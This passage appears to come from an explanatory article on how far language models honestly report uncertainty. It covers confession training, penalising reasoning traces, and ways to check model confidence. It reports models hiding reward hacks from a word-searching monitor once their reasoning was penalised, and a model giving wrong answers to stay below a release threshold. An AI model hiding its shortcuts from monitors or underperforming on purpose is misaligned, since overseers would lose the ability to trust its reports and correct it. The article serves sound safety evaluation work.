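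Barak and colleagues found that the training made models that had misbehaved more likely to admit that they had failed an objective, and less likely to say they were unsure whether they had misbehaved. Some of the earlier doubt may have been feigned, but the models may also have learned to examine their answers more carefully.

Confessions can miss three things that matter when judging whether a model was deceptive. A model that doesn't realise it is guessing won't confess to it, and most of the missed failures came from real confusion. Confessions can also omit motives. In a test where a high score would have stopped the model's release, some confessions admitted to wrong answers but not to giving them in order to stay below the limit. Because confessions have a fixed format, they may also leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

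A confession doesn't correct the original reply either, so a traveller who reads "certainly" is still misled unless someone shows them the confession or uses it to change the answer. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept, with limited data and computing power.

### The risk of penalising written reasoning

A developer might penalise a model when its reasoning trace contains doubts that its reply leaves out. The model could then learn to mention its doubts in the reply, or to stop writing them in the trace.

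Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains evidence of the second outcome, though for reward hacks instead of doubts. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The report describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacks also applied to the model's written reasoning.

According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run. But signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention hacking less.

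The 61% fall is a count of words, so it overstates how many hacks went unacknowledged. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Unacknowledged hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and acknowledged ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that searched for telltale words would have reported a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

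Training could plausibly affect expressed doubt in the same way. If it penalised "I'm not sure about Mondays" in the trace, the model might stop writing it but remain just as unsure. A judge would then lose one of the best signs of false certainty. The damage could be greater than for shortcuts, because a model may need to write out alternatives to work out how sure it is, as Podolak and Verma found with DeepSeek. This is an inference by analogy, because Google's run did not measure doubt.

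Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers can also penalise reasoning by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A lack of doubts in a reasoning trace is already weak evidence that a model was sure, and it is even weaker for these models.

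### What to check in practice

A developer can save a copy of the model before training it to report its confidence, then compare the two versions' sampled answers. A convenient measure of the difference is half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's share. If "open" went from 60% to 100% and "closed" from 40% to 0%, the result is (0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.4, a change the developer should explain. The model may have learned more about the subject, which the developer can check by testing its accuracy on new questions. The developer should also keep at least one estimate of the model's own confidence, such as a probe, out of the reward, and search the training logs for traces that reached the grader.

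An outside evaluator usually has only the finished model, but can afford to resample it. Eikema and colleagues paid about $25 to have GPT-5 score 20 samples for each of some 1,000 questions. If the developer trained the model on agreement among samples, though, a good result on this test is weak evidence of candour. The evaluator should then use a test the developer didn't train on, such as bets with different penalties for errors, and report accuracy alongside faithfulness. The evaluator should also ask whether training rewarded or penalised anything in the reasoning traces, because that affects how strongly a trace with no sign of deception counts as evidence.

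A user can put the same question to the model in five new chats, with any memory feature turned off. If each answer had a 60% chance of being "open" and a 40% chance of being "closed", all five would agree only about 9% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, even when the answers include the word "certainly". Agreement is less informative, because a model may always give the same guess. If the claim matters, the user should check the source, in this case the museum's website.
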